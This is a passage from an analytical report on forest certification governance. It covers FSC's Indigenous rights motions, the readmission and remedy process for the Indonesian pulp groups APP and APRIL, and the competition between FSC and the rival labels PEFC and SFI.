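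FSC's members have voted to reduce their own weight before, in 1996, when they gave companies a larger share of the votes. But FSC could not certify forests without companies. Indigenous peoples have a strong moral claim, but they have nothing comparable to withhold from FSC's existing members.

Two other motions at Panama dealt with Indigenous peoples. Members passed Motion 37, on making certification easier for them, but the same lists show that Motion 10, on peoples living in voluntary isolation, failed. Motion 10 would have amended one of the criteria under Principle 3. The usual consent process cannot protect people who avoid outsiders, because a company would have to contact them to ask for their consent.

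### Evidence from the forests

McDermott and colleagues found only a few studies of how certification affects Indigenous peoples in the northern forests, most of them about FSC. The studies rely largely on interviews, audit reports and single cases, which can show how people experienced certification but can't reliably show what would have happened without it.

The most favourable Canadian evidence comes from FSC Canada, which has an interest in the result. In 1925, Ontario created a 700,000-hectare game preserve north-east of Lake Superior. This forced two First Nations off their land and deprived them and three others of their treaty right to hunt and trap there. Their chiefs campaigned for decades. In 2006 they reached agreements with Tembec, which held the logging licence and had to show that it respected Indigenous rights in order to get FSC certification. Staff from the communities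 now review logging plans before work begins and visit sites with the company's foresters when necessary. In 2021 a ten-member board that included four chiefs set up the company that now holds the forest's licence. All 1.5 million hectares of the forest have been certified since an audit in November 2023.

Certification plausibly helped, since the chiefs made their breakthrough when a company wanted a certificate. Ontario also helped make the new arrangement possible by starting a pilot scheme for sharing revenue with the communities and by planning to stop managing one of the forests.

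FSC Canada's other example, the Burns Lake Community Forest in British Columbia, is weaker evidence. It lies on the territory of the Wet'suwet'en and Carrier peoples, and in its early years it had poor relations with local First Nations and no means of sharing profits with them. It now divides its profits equally between its First Nations partners and its shareholders, and First Nations bodies hold half the seats on its board. But it reorganised its licence and management in 2015, two years before it was certified, so certification may have confirmed a reform already under way. Crystal Fisher, the forest's president, gives a better reason to value certification, which is that the First Nations will still have to be consulted when the board's members change.

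Indigenous peoples who run forests themselves may also be unable to get certified. Several studies have found that Indigenous-owned forestry companies, many of them small, struggle with the cost and paperwork of certification, which Motion 37 presumably aims to address. Schemes in Canada also differ in the protection they offer. The National Aboriginal Forestry Association withdrew from a review of the rival Canadian Standards Association scheme because the scheme's standard had no separate criterion on Aboriginal peoples.

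In Sweden, researchers interviewed Sámi reindeer herders, who graze their animals in forests that companies log. Two studies, published in 2007 and 2009, found that FSC's rules had widened the area over which companies must consult herders to include winter grazing forests that consultations under the Swedish Forest Act had left out. In Johansson's 2014 study of one county, herders felt that companies had become more aware of herders' problems, but reported that important grazing land was steadily deteriorating because companies did not really act on what they heard. In the 2007 study, by Sandström and Widmark, herders described the consultations as "information sharing" or "dialogue" with little influence over decisions.

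Interviews cannot establish how much of the damage to grazing land comes from certified logging, but the herders are well placed to say whether anybody acted on their objections. Certification seems to have brought them more meetings but little more power. At the Panama session, Niila Inga, the European member of FSC's Indigenous committee, called Principle 3 "really good", with room for improvement in some areas. The Swedish findings suggest that the weakness lies more in how companies apply the principle than in the principle itself.

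A study of the Evenk community of Tokma in Siberia found benefits of a different kind. After consultations under the Russian standard, a certified company built a winter road, helped to renovate the post office and airport, provided medical equipment and supplied timber. These things are valuable in a remote village, but a company might also offer them to people who have no power to refuse it. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the protection of Indigenous rights was more comprehensive in Canada than in Russia.

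There is less evidence from the tropics. Mahanty and McDermott (2013) compared consent requirements and their implementation in Canada and Brazil, and found that government laws and policies could do much to support or undermine them. This agrees with the Cree case, in which an FSC decision raised a question that only governments could settle. Consent is simplest where the community controls the forest. In Ixtlán de Juárez, in Oaxaca, Mexico, the community assembly makes the decisions and the profits go to the community or back into the forest, according to Alina Liviet Santiago, who chairs FSC's Indigenous committee.

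Where outside companies hold the logging rights, Indigenous representatives give a bleaker account. Praful Lakra, the committee's member for Asia, said that many communities in India and the wider region do not see their right of consent respected. African delegates to a forum described by the FSC Indigenous Foundation reported difficulties in applying that right and poor recognition of customary land rights. Earthsight's *NGOs urge ‘immediate’ reform at ethical wood label to fight global deforestation* quotes Trésor Nzila Kendet, a Congolese human rights campaigner, who said that certification should stop ignoring the "continued marginalisation" of Indigenous peoples in forest management. These people have direct knowledge, but their statements do not show how often certifiers approve companies that lack consent. In some Indonesian communities, companies have already cleared the forest,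 and the dispute is now over how to repair the harm.

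## Readmitting companies that cleared forest

The Indonesian dispute centres on two pulp and paper groups. Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) is part of the Sinar Mas conglomerate, and Asia Pacific Resources International Holdings (APRIL) is part of Royal Golden Eagle (RGE). According to the campaign group Rainforest Action Network, the two have cleared more than 2 million hectares of Indonesian rainforest for plantations and caused hundreds of conflicts with Indigenous peoples and other communities. FSC cut its ties with both, then in 2022 adopted a rule that gave them a way to return. They had more to gain from the rule than almost anyone else, so its adoption is a good test of whether equal chambers prevent capture.

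### Two rules that kept companies out

Until 2022, FSC would not normally certify a plantation that had replaced natural forest after November 1994. Without such a rule, a company could clear a rainforest, plant acacia, manage the acacia carefully and sell it under FSC's label. But the rule applied to land, not companies, so a group that had cleared forest in Sumatra could still have had a plantation elsewhere certified.

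FSC's Policy for Association closes that gap. Forest Peoples Programme, which has supported affected communities in Indonesia for nearly 20 years, lists the policy's six unacceptable activities in *The Forest Stewardship Councils Remedy Framework* (2025): deforestation, destruction of high conservation values, illegal logging or timber trading, violations of human and traditional rights, violations of workers' rights, and the use of genetically modified organisms. A firm that signs FSC's trademark licence commits its entire corporate group to avoiding these activities, so the whole group can lose its certificates because of one subsidiary's conduct. FSC's board can cut ties with a group, which FSC calls disassociation, only after mediation or investigation has failed. FSC disassociated from APP in October 2007 and from APRIL in August 2013.

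Barring the land from certification did not help the people who had lived on it. Even if a company that had cleared a forest in 1995 returned half the land and compensated every family, its plantation would still be ineligible.

### The vote in Bali

In August 2022 the board approved a new Policy to Address Conversion, but FSC could not apply it until members had changed the Principles and Criteria. The board therefore put Motion 37 to the assembly that met in Bali that October. According to FSC (2023), the new rules treat cleared land in two ways:

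- Land converted after 31 December 2020 is not eligible for certification.
- Land converted between 1 December 1994 and 31 December 2020 can become eligible if the company makes up for the environmental and social harm.

This change was weaker on eligibility, since the old rule already excluded land cleared after 2020, but it added the duty to repair. FSC presented it as a stronger position on conversion.

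Members passed the motion on 13 October. Preferred by Nature, a non-profit certifier, published the vote by chamber, and Earthsight published partial figures for three motions that failed at the same assembly. Each chamber counts for a third of the vote, so the missing social chamber figures for Motions 30 and 54 can be calculated from the others to within a point or two.

| Motion | Economic (% for) | Environmental (% for) | Social (% for) | Overall (% for) | Result |
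|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37: new cut-off date, with remedy | 71 | 90 | 86 | 83 | Passed |
| 30: tracking volumes of certified wood | 46 | 90 | about 86 | 74 | Failed |
| 54: firms advertising chain-of-custody certificates must handle some certified wood | 26 | 93 | about 88 | 69 | Failed |
| 5: change of culture at FSC's head office | 29 | majority | majority | 52 | Failed |

The economic chamber could not have passed the change to the conversion rule alone, and it was the least enthusiastic of the three chambers. Earthsight reports that 90 per cent of the environmental chamber voted in favour, yet calls the change one of the most cynical examples of the wood industry organising to get its way. It also says that pulp and paper companies had lobbied for the change for years, which is probably true.

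The charge fits Motions 30 and 54 much better. Both had more than two thirds of the overall vote, and only the economic chamber's veto stopped them. Motion 5 had only 52 per cent, so it would have failed even without a veto. The vote on Motion 30 was close, and three years later members in Panama passed a roadmap for a volume control system, so the veto mainly delayed the change. Companies also lost a vote in Bali, on Motion 34. Earthsight says the motion would have let FSC expel members for denigrating it, including those who had signed a critical open letter that Earthsight organised in 2021. In the economic chamber 73 per cent supported it, but the other two chambers rejected it.

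Supporters of Motion 37 mainly argued that a company with no hope of returning has no reason to compensate anybody, while one that wants a certificate can be required to. They were also thinking of smaller growers. Preferred by Nature's *Resounding "yes" to motion 37* (2022) quotes its director, Peter Feilberg, welcoming the fact that small forest businesses on land converted after 1994 could now join. It adds that much of the world's conversion to rubber happened after 1994, so tyre makers might now use FSC. As a certifier, Preferred by Nature gains from new clients, but its point about small businesses still holds. Richard Donovan, a member of the economic chamber who had attended assemblies for almost 30 years, argued that the 1994 date had kept FSC from influencing forestry in many tropical areas.

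Gemma Tillack of Rainforest Action Network, who led the campaign against the motion, called readmitting APP and APRIL a "massive risk" to FSC's reputation. Moving the cut-off date by 26 years also sets a precedent, because a company that clears forest today could reasonably hope that FSC will move it again. Members tried to limit the risk by also passing Motion 45, which called for a tighter remedy package. It is hard to say whether they struck the right balance, because that depends on whether companies repair the damage.

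### What a company must do to return

FSC's board approved the Remedy Framework in December 2022. Forest Peoples Programme describes seven steps:

1. FSC decides whether the company may enter the process and which firms belong to its group. The two sign a memorandum of understanding, and the company sets up a complaints procedure and a process for seeking consent.
2. The company identifies the areas it affected. An independent assessor, whom FSC must approve, establishes who suffered harm and what they lost, and the communities choose the harms that matter most to them.
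3. The company negotiates a remedy plan with the communities, often over several months, and submits it to FSC for approval.
4. The company carries out the plan, for example by returning land, restoring forest or paying compensation.
5. A third-party verifier checks that the company has repaired all the priority harms and that the communities accept the result.
6. FSC decides whether to take the company back. If it does, the company can apply to a certifier in the usual way.
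7. The company repairs the remaining harms.

The company must restore and conserve more forest than it destroyed. The verifier must also confirm at several stages that communities have given free, prior and informed consent, and the company may not continue without that confirmation. On paper, this gives villagers far more power than they have in an ordinary FSC audit. However, a company can rejoin FSC before it has repaired the lesser harms, and after that FSC can pressure it mainly by threatening to expel it again.

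### A slow start in Indonesia

APRIL signed its memorandum in November 2023, and an assessor began work the same month. According to FSC's *Asia Pacific Resources International Holdings Ltd. Group (APRIL)*, the process had no verifier until June 2024, so for seven months nobody was in place to make the checks the framework relies on.

Forest Peoples Programme, whose staff and local partners visited nine communities in Sumatra and East Kalimantan in November 2024, reports that APRIL's process has left out key steps. It found nobody obtaining or verifying consent, and no joint mapping of customary land with the people who use it. It also says company security staff and police were still targeting villagers who defended their land rights. The organisation is not neutral, because it works on the communities' behalf, but FSC's own documents support part of the complaint. According to FSC's *Systems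 development for implementation of remedy* (2025), the guide to obtaining consent was still at "Draft 0" in October 2025, almost two years after the process began.

Deciding which firms belong to a group has also proved difficult. Earthsight's *FSC must terminate negotiations with paper giant APRIL* cites an October 2024 investigation by The Gecko Project in which insiders alleged that RGE secretly controlled six other pulp and paper companies. If an owner can hide a subsidiary, it can keep clearing forest through one firm while another makes amends. Under its newer rules, FSC therefore considers who controls a firm as well as who owns its shares, and it can presume that a firm belongs to a group unless the company shows otherwise.

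APP signed its memorandum in May 2024, covering Indonesia and China. FSC suspended the process in January 2025, after Jackson Wijaya, sole beneficial owner of the North American paper company Domtar, became sole beneficial owner of APP as well. FSC commissioned a legal review of what this meant for the size of the group, then lifted the suspension in July before the review was complete. FSC reasoned in *Stakeholders call for scaled up and accelerated remedy* (2025) that APP would owe remedy whatever the lawyers concluded, and that further delay put people's access to it at risk. Campaigners wanted FSC to wait and to disclose fully who owned what, according to Mongabay's *Pulp and paper giant APP moves closer to regaining FSC stamp* (2025). FSC's reasoning is sound for firms that certainly belong to APP, but weaker for firms whose membership is unclear, because the review was supposed to help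 settle which firms had to take part.

In the same month, APRIL hired Kim Carstensen, FSC's former head. Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper* reports that campaign groups saw a potential conflict of interest, which FSC denied, and that Carstensen could still vote as an individual member. One individual's vote has very little weight, and inside knowledge of how FSC makes decisions is worth much more to a company seeking readmission. The chambers offer no protection against a company hiring someone with that knowledge.

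The most serious incident came on 22 September 2025, when staff of Toba Pulp Lestari, which FSC counts as part of APRIL's group, clashed with protesters at a concession in North Sumatra and people were injured. Within days, FSC suspended APRIL's memorandum, citing reports of attacks on members of an Indigenous community, and asked for an independent investigation. APRIL (2025) called the suspension premature but said that violence by anyone was contrary to its commitments.

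### The fight over Motion 28

FSC's members met in Panama a month later. Motion 28 proposed extra safeguards for the remedy process, and the people who spoke for affected villagers disagreed about it.

Mangarah Silalahi represents the Indonesian Communication Forum on Community Forestry, which supports 12 villages in Sumatra and Kalimantan. More than 5,000 people had signed petitions authorising him to speak for them. In *We are hungry for rights, not years of waiting*, Holst reports that Silalahi objected to the motion because its nine new requirements would delay remedy for people who had lost their forest 25 years earlier and were "tired of procedures".

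The industry's representative agreed with him. Purwadi Soeprihanto is secretary-general of the Association of Indonesian Forest Concession Holders, whose members hold the licences to log and plant. Soeprihanto (2025), in *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress*, argued that FSC should improve the framework while using it rather than add requirements midway. He pointed out that Brazil, Thailand and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were watching to see whether remedy could work in practice. Although he was writing for a trade association, he called on FSC members in Indonesia's name to reject the motion.

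Tillack supported Motion 28, as did Patrick Anderson of Forest Peoples Programme. Tillack said that amendments made in Panama allowed remedy to continue while FSC strengthened the process, and that the motion applied only to groups FSC had disassociated from. Anderson was concerned that assessors were working before villagers knew what was being assessed. The motion would have required training, information and help with negotiation, which he expected to make remedy faster in the long run.

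Silalahi's worry is understandable, but the delays up to then had other causes. Violence had stopped APRIL's process, a change of owner had stopped APP's, and the guide to consent was unfinished. Villagers who understand the process are also better able to refuse a poor offer, which helps them even if the process takes longer.

Members rejected the motion. FSC published no count by chamber, so it is unclear whether companies vetoed it or enough social members shared Silalahi's fear of delay. Salem Jones, FSC's director of system integrity, had told a session in Panama that FSC would develop its verification tools whether or not the motion passed. FSC may therefore introduce some of the safeguards anyway, but passing the motion would have given members more power to insist on them.

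### The two companies in 2026

APRIL submitted the investigation report on Toba Pulp Lestari in February 2026 and a plan of action in March, and on 3 June FSC found that APRIL had met the conditions. But on 28 May APRIL had announced changes to its wood-sourcing policy. FSC (2026) understood these to mean that APRIL would buy from companies reported to have cleared forest after 2020, including PT Mayawana Persada and PT Industrial Forest Plantation, so it kept the suspension in place while it examined whether APRIL could enforce its commitments. APRIL told Earthsight that both suppliers had adopted no-deforestation policies and that it was still keen to carry out the remedy process.

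APRIL also planned to relax the cut-off date for its suppliers from 2015 to 31 December 2020. FSC objected that the 2015 date had been an important reason for talking to APRIL. But FSC's own members had adopted the same 2020 date in Bali, which made it harder for FSC to object.

On 19 November 2026 Indonesia revoked the forest permit of APRIL's subsidiary Riau Andalan Pulp and Paper, which covered 338,536 hectares in Riau province. MET Magazine's *Indonesia Revokes Forestry Licence for APRIL Group's RAPP in Riau* reports that a government task force had found recurring peat fires, more than 18,000 hectares of oil palm, and unauthorised mining. The company said it respected the government's authority and that it and APRIL together employed more than 41,000 people. By 24 November it had received the decree and was studying the reasons for the revocation, according to CNN Indonesia's *RAPP Pelajari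 Sebab Pemerintah Cabut Izin Manfaatkan Hutan 338 Ribu Ha* (2026).

Under the decree, the subsidiary must still restore the environment, but the land returns to the state. This complicates any remedy there, because a company cannot give villagers land that it no longer controls. The villagers may instead have to negotiate with the government, which is not a party to FSC's framework.

FSC's records show no second suspension of APP, but the company has made little visible progress. In early 2026 FSC's *Asia Pulp and Paper (APP)* listed no verified stage of remedy, and the verifier had not confirmed that the company's complaints procedure or consent policies met the required standards. Neither group appears to have moved past the baseline assessment, so Silalahi's villagers are probably still waiting.

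### Staying or leaving

Some critics accept that FSC's procedures are fair but think it cannot do its job. In their view, the chambers got hostile interests to agree on standards, but this did not transform commercial forestry or stop tropical deforestation, because markets and governments matter more than FSC's rules. Companies have more money and staff than campaign groups, and they can sell to buyers who do not ask for a label. Campaigners must then choose between endorsing a scheme that changes little and leaving it. If enough of them leave, the scheme loses the credibility that made it worth joining.

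APRIL's case largely supports them. The prospect of a certificate was enough to get APRIL to commission an independent investigation and draw up a plan within about six months, but it didn't keep APRIL from relaxing its sourcing rules, even though FSC had suspended it at the time. A single government decree then affected the company's land more than thirteen years of disassociation by FSC had.

Greenpeace International let its FSC membership lapse in 2018. It thought certification could work where governments and civil society were strong, but it no longer trusted FSC to protect forests consistently, particularly in high-risk regions. Fern, a European forest campaign group, had already left in 2011. Earthsight says many of the departed founders had come to see FSC as a tool for timber extraction. Greenpeace remained interested, though, and one of its advisers, Grant Rosoman, spoke at a session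 in Panama on remedy about how to trace control through offshore companies.

The environmental groups that stayed in FSC have mostly practical reasons. Earthsight, a critic of FSC, says the more independent ones are trying to limit the worst damage and close loopholes from inside. WWF Indonesia supports the remedy process because it hopes for better results for forests and communities. In FSC's *Continuous learning for environmental and social healing* (2025), Kokok Yulianto of WWF Indonesia says Indonesia has at least 800,000 hectares of degraded forest to restore, and describes remedy as "the last chance, or one of the options".

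Under FSC's voting rules, when members leave a chamber, their voting power passes to those who remain. Suppose a chamber has 100 members with equal votes, and 50 of them oppose any compromise with the pulp companies, enough to block a motion. If 20 of them resign in protest, the other 30 hold only 37.5 per cent of the chamber's vote and can no longer block it. Some of FSC's sternest critics had already left the environmental chamber when 90 per cent of its vote went to Motion 37.

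## Rival certificates: PEFC and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative

Companies can also leave FSC or do without it. APRIL and APP have spent years trying to get back into FSC, and both are international stakeholder members of its main rival, PEFC (PEFC, 2025). PEFC endorses a national scheme in Indonesia that covers about 4.5 million hectares. FSC holds a corporate group responsible for the conduct of every firm in it, but PEFC looks only at the forest under audit. PEFC told Earthsight in a February 2026 letter that a certificate confirms compliance within the audited area and does not approve what happens elsewhere. It acknowledged that Indonesian law permits some conversion outside certified areas and said it was addressing the risk. It defended the approach as a way to bring defined areas under independent checks first, after which certification depends on continued compliance.

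FSC's economic chamber can veto a stricter rule. If the rule passes, a company that opposed it can still move its forests to another label, an option that FSC's voting rules don't take into account.

### Certificates founded by owners and industry

American foresters were certifying one another half a century before FSC existed. *New Governance and Industry Culture* (Schulz, 2013) traces the practice to the American Tree Farm System of the early 1940s, in which state foresters and timber companies enforced standards together. So not everyone welcomed FSC when it arrived in 1993. *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (Kadam, 2022) describes landowners and companies who found FSC's requirements complicated and expensive and doubted that its governance would represent them fairly. They had some reason to doubt it, since business held only a quarter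 of FSC's vote until 1996.

The American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade body, founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994 in response to FSC. At first the association wrote the standard and each company reported on its own compliance, so SFI had neither an independent rule-maker nor an independent auditor. It acquired both by stages. Kadam's account gives these dates:

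- 1995: the association set up an outside panel to advise the scheme.
- 1998: companies could choose an independent audit.
- 2000: a new board took over the standard, with companies holding 40 per cent of the seats.
- 2002: SFI adopted a three-chamber model like FSC's.
- 2005: PEFC endorsed SFI.
- 2007: SFI became fully independent of the trade association.

In Europe, the resistance came largely from small private owners. A family with 20 hectares of spruce could hardly afford an inspection designed for a state forest, and many families felt that environmental groups were telling them how to manage land they had owned for generations. Forest owners' organisations from eleven countries founded PEFC in 1999 as the Pan European Forest Certification scheme. It changed its name when it spread beyond Europe.

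PEFC's forest standards vary by country. Each national member develops its own system, which PEFC compares with an international benchmark and puts to a vote of its General Assembly. In May 2025 the assembly endorsed the systems of Türkiye and Lithuania and a forest standard for Croatia, according to PEFC (2026). In Laos, companies asked for a national scheme, and the government's forestry department is developing one with PEFC's Vietnamese member. They expect to submit it in 2027. FSC also has national standards, but they must all follow one global text that its three chambers control.

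### Equal seats, different occupants

Environmental, social and economic interests have equal voting power on SFI's 18-member board. SFI has called these groups chambers, for example in a press release announcing new directors (SFI (2018)). The board approves SFI's standards after public consultation and technical review. This formal structure is much like FSC's, but different people sit in the chambers.

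One list of SFI's directors names six from the economic sector, including the heads of the timber companies Canfor and Sierra Pacific Industries, and five each from the environmental and social sectors, which suggests two vacancies. The environmental directors came from the American branch of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, the Nature Conservancy of Canada, Ducks Unlimited Canada, the Arbor Day Foundation and the Society of American Foresters. These are serious organisations, but none is known for campaigning against logging companies, and the last is a professional body for foresters. The social sector may include universities, government agencies and family forest owners. One of its directors ran a university institute for the use of wood, but another led the timber section of the steelworkers' union and a third led a First Nations forestry council.

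In FSC, a family selling timber would normally belong to the economic chamber, and campaigners such as Greenpeace sat in the environmental chamber until they chose to leave. SFI's equal shares therefore protect against companies outvoting everyone else, but do less to ensure that companies face opponents. FSC's members also elect its directors and can overrule them at the General Assembly, whereas SFI's board makes the final decision on its own standard.

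PEFC's assembly has no chambers. Its votes belong to the national members and to international stakeholder members, which are mostly companies and associations. The May 2024 assembly had 142 eligible votes (PEFC (2024)). PEFC wrote that under its procedures "no single stakeholder or stakeholder group can become too powerful" (PEFC's *Our Board of Directors* (2019)).

Of PEFC's 33 stakeholder members at the end of 2025, however, 31 were companies, trade associations or associations of forest owners. The other two were Building and Wood Workers' International, a federation of trade unions, and RECOFTC, which supports community forestry in Asia. Both sent apologies for missing the 2024 assembly. None of the 33 was an environmental campaign group. National members also vote, and some may be better balanced, since each country arranges its own. PEFC seems aware of the gap, because its latest annual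 review particularly encourages environmental and social groups to join.

| | FSC | SFI | PEFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the top-level rules | Members, over 1,200 of them | An 18-member board | National and stakeholder members |
| How the scheme divides power | Three chambers with a third of the vote each | Three sectors with equal voting power | No chambers |
| Board | 12 directors, four from each chamber | 18 directors, six seats for each sector | Chair, two vice-chairs and two to twelve others |
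| Founders | Environmental groups, traders and community organisations | American paper and timber industry | European forest owners |

### More forest, fewer factories

PEFC's schemes covered 296 million hectares at the end of 2025, compared with FSC's 171.4 million. PEFC's area shrank by 1.2 million hectares during the year, while FSC reported growth of 7.4 per cent, or nearly 12 million hectares. PEFC's lead depends heavily on SFI, which began in the American paper industry and accounts for 144.9 million of PEFC's hectares, or 49 per cent. Of those, 116.3 million are in Canada.

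Among manufacturers, FSC had nearly five times as many chain-of-custody certificates as PEFC, which had 13,977. Manufacturers seem to want FSC's label more than forest owners do, as one would expect if it is harder to earn and better known than PEFC's.

Adding the two totals would double-count the many forests that carry both labels. In mid-2017, 71.1 million of the 431.4 million certified hectares were under both schemes (PEFC (2018)), and by mid-2020 the figure was about 95 million (PEFC (2021)). Textile Exchange estimates in its *Materials Market Report* (2025) that about 1.5 per cent of the world's forests had both labels in 2024 and 9.7 per cent had at least one. That is roughly 60 million hectares with both. The end of certification in Russia probably explains much of the fall since 2020.

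Certifying a forest under two schemes makes sense for an owner who already meets the stricter standard, because the second certificate costs little extra and lets the owner sell to customers who insist on either. But two audits of the same forest look wasteful, and PEFC's head said in 2018 that every hectare certified twice was one too many, blaming demands for market access.

### Two predictions about competition

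Some people expect competition between labels to lower standards, because producers pick the cheapest label that customers will accept, and the strict scheme has to relax its rules or lose its forests. Others expect competition to raise the weaker label's standards, because critics compare the schemes in public, buyers start to avoid the weaker one, and its owners have to improve it. Both outcomes are plausible.

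Suppose the producer harvests 50,000 cubic metres of timber a year. Meeting the strict standard costs €250,000 a year in audits, paperwork and trees left standing, while meeting the easy one costs €40,000. The producer compares these costs with the higher price that each label brings.

| Situation | Strict label (€ a year) | Easy label (€ a year) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay €4 more per cubic metre for the strict label and €2.50 for the easy one | 200,000 − 250,000 = −50,000 | 125,000 − 40,000 = 85,000 | Easy |
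| The strict scheme drops its most expensive rules and prices hold | 200,000 − 100,000 = 100,000 | 125,000 − 40,000 = 85,000 | Strict, now weaker |
| Critics discredit the easy label, so its gain falls to €0.50 and the strict label's rises to €6 | 300,000 − 250,000 = 50,000 | 25,000 − 40,000 = −15,000 | Strict |
| The easy scheme tightens its rules and prices return to the first row | 200,000 − 250,000 = −50,000 | 125,000 − 90,000 = 35,000 | Easy, now stronger |

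The second row is the race to the bottom and the fourth is the push upwards. The producer is the same in both, so the outcome depends on what buyers notice and what they will pay for. Even in the fourth row, the easy scheme need not become as strict as its rival. It could stop tightening as soon as buyers were satisfied, and it would lose its producers if its cost rose above €125,000, half the cost of the strict label.

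The economists Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon modelled such a contest in *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014). In their model, consumers want green products but cannot see how green any product is. An environmental group and the industry can each offer a label, and firms choose between them. Fischer and Lyon found that the two labels together may do less for the environment than the environmental group's label alone, even if both are perfectly accurate.

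An easy label helps the environment when it attracts firms that would otherwise have had no certificate, and harms it when it attracts firms that would otherwise have taken a strict one. Suppose each strict certificate does 10 units of good and each easy one does 3. Thirty firms with the strict label do 300 units. If an easy label then attracts 60 firms, 15 of them from the strict scheme, the total rises to 330. If 25 of the 60 come from the strict scheme, it falls to 230. The size of an industry scheme is therefore poor evidence of its value unless one knows what its members would have done without it.

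Schulz also raises the concern that voluntary schemes can displace stricter legislation. If an industry label persuades a legislature that the forests are well managed, comparing the label with FSC's leaves out the law that might otherwise have passed.

### What happened to the standards

SFI's history supports the optimists' view. The scheme began with companies assessing their own work, and within thirteen years it had independent audits, equal sectors on its board and a separate legal existence. A trade association would probably not have given up that much control if nobody had been comparing its scheme with FSC. The sociologist Christine Overdevest made this argument in a historical case study, *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010), which found that public comparisons with FSC put pressure on the industry-backed schemes to raise their standards, a process known as ratcheting.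 In January 2026 French environmental groups published another comparison, of the newly revised French standards of FSC and PEFC, covering subjects including biodiversity, pesticides and adaptation to climate change (WWF France's *Analyse des évolutions 2025 des référentiels de certification des forêts françaises* (2026)).

A case study of this kind can show that SFI changed after criticism, but not how much it would have changed anyway. Better governance also does not prove that the rules for cutting trees became stricter, and checking that requires reading the standards.

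Kadam tracked changes in the requirements of three intergovernmental lists of forestry criteria and of the FSC and SFI standards. Kadam sorted the requirements into seven categories, such as ecological, economic or institutional, and counted how many were new, removed, merged, split or reworded in each period.

| New requirements | FSC, 1994–2005 | FSC, 2005–2015 | SFI, 1995–2005 | SFI, 2005–2015 |
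|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 17 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Ecological | 13 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Social and cultural | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Institutional or administrative | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Legal or productive | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In its first decade, SFI added mostly organisational and procedural requirements, which fits a scheme that was separating from a trade association. In its second decade, nearly half of its new requirements were ecological. Kadam suggests that FSC may have been instrumental in this shift, but names another possible cause, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005, a large international study that drew policymakers' attention to the benefits ecosystems provide.

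Counting changes is also a poor way to measure strictness, because a new duty to train staff counts as much as a new limit on felling. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (2020), by Devin Judge-Lord, Constance McDermott and Benjamin Cashore, compares FSC's American standard with SFI's. It separates the number of issues a standard covers, how specific and binding its requirements are, and how much performance it demands. SFI's limit on the average size of a clear-cut, 120 acres, is specific and binding. Halving it would make the standard more demanding without adding an issue or making the rule more specific, so a count of new requirements would miss the change. The paper describes both schemes as adding requirements over time without becoming alike, so neither prediction fits neatly.

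Kadam notes that critics have also accused FSC of lowering its standards to attract companies. Its rule on plantations that replaced natural forest may be an example. PEFC's benchmark generally excludes such plantations if the conversion happened after 2010. In 2022 FSC moved its own cutoff from a much earlier date to 2020, although it also demands remedy for the earlier damage. Competition for plantation companies may have contributed to the change, but members had other reasons for it, and nobody can tell from the vote how much each one mattered.

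### Who decides which label counts

Few people who buy a table compare forestry standards. Builders, retailers and governments make the choice for them, and the schemes have competed hardest for these large buyers.

The longest fight concerned LEED, a rating system for green buildings run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. Developers earn points towards a higher rating for features such as efficient heating. In the 2000s a project could earn one point if at least half of its wood products, by cost, were FSC-certified, but SFI wood did not count. One point is a small part of a rating, but architects who wanted it had to specify FSC timber for a whole building.

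SFI and its allies in the timber industry wanted the same treatment as FSC. FSC's supporters answered that a credit for leadership should not go to a scheme founded by the industry. The council spent several years drafting a benchmark for judging any forestry scheme, and put it to its members in 2010. A majority voted in favour, but the proposal failed because it needed two thirds. As in FSC's own assembly, the voting rule favoured the existing arrangement, which in this case benefited FSC.

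SFI's supporters then went to politicians. In 2011 and 2012, the governors of Maine and Georgia issued orders favouring green-building systems that gave the rival forestry labels equal credit. In 2016 the council opened a trial route for SFI wood to count. The latest version, LEED v5, lets PEFC-certified wood and paper earn credits, according to PEFC, which includes SFI's forests in its own total. PEFC welcomes the change as giving builders more choice.

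The failed benchmark was probably the best of these options. A credit gives SFI no reason to improve if it is reserved for FSC, because no improvement would qualify SFI, or if it is open to every label. With a published benchmark, SFI would have known what it had to change, and the same benchmark would have applied to FSC.

In 2004 the British government's timber advisers assessed the main schemes against the government's own criteria for public procurement. They accepted FSC certificates as evidence of sustainable forestry, but PEFC and SFI certificates only as evidence that the timber was legal. PEFC and SFI changed their rules, and the government accepted them the following year. This is good evidence that a buyer can press schemes to raise their standards, because the buyer was large, the criteria were public and the changes came quickly. The pressure eased once the schemes had passed,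 because a public buyer then had no reason to prefer one label to another.

The European Union's 2014 procurement directive requires public authorities that ask for a particular label to accept labels with equivalent requirements. A town council cannot insist on FSC paper, so it matters who judges equivalence and how often they reassess it. The Dutch government has a standing committee that judges this, the Timber Procurement Assessment Committee. In February 2025 its representatives observed a PEFC visit to Malaysia, whose national scheme PEFC endorses. An independent consultant then recommended better consent procedures, clearer maps, stronger handling of complaints and better auditing. The Malaysian body has included these recommendations in its review of the scheme. The weaknesses are serious for a scheme that PEFC had already endorsed, and a government buyer's interest may help get them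 fixed.

Public authorities can also create demand for a label directly. The European Commission has recognised a PEFC certificate as proof that wood burned for energy meets EU sustainability rules, and 109 companies obtained it within six months of its launch.

Public forest owners also choose between labels. In Germany, PEFC covered 79.3 per cent of the forest in 2024 and FSC 10.9 per cent, after the state of Hesse had withdrawn more than 340,000 hectares from FSC (Umweltbundesamt's *Indicator* (2025)). Leaving the stricter scheme may have little effect on a government's official statistics, because the United Nations indicator of certified forest draws on the records of both schemes (Our World in Data's *Forest certified for sustainable use* (2026)). A forest that leaves one scheme but stays in the other still counts as certified.

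England's official indicator also combines FSC and PEFC certification, and put the certified area at 310,000 hectares in 2025 (*Area of forestry land under certified sustainable management schemes*). Combining them is easier to defend there, because FSC and PEFC auditors in Britain both work from the UK Woodland Assurance Standard. Because the requirements are the same, the labels can differ only in how well auditors check that forests meet them.

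## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

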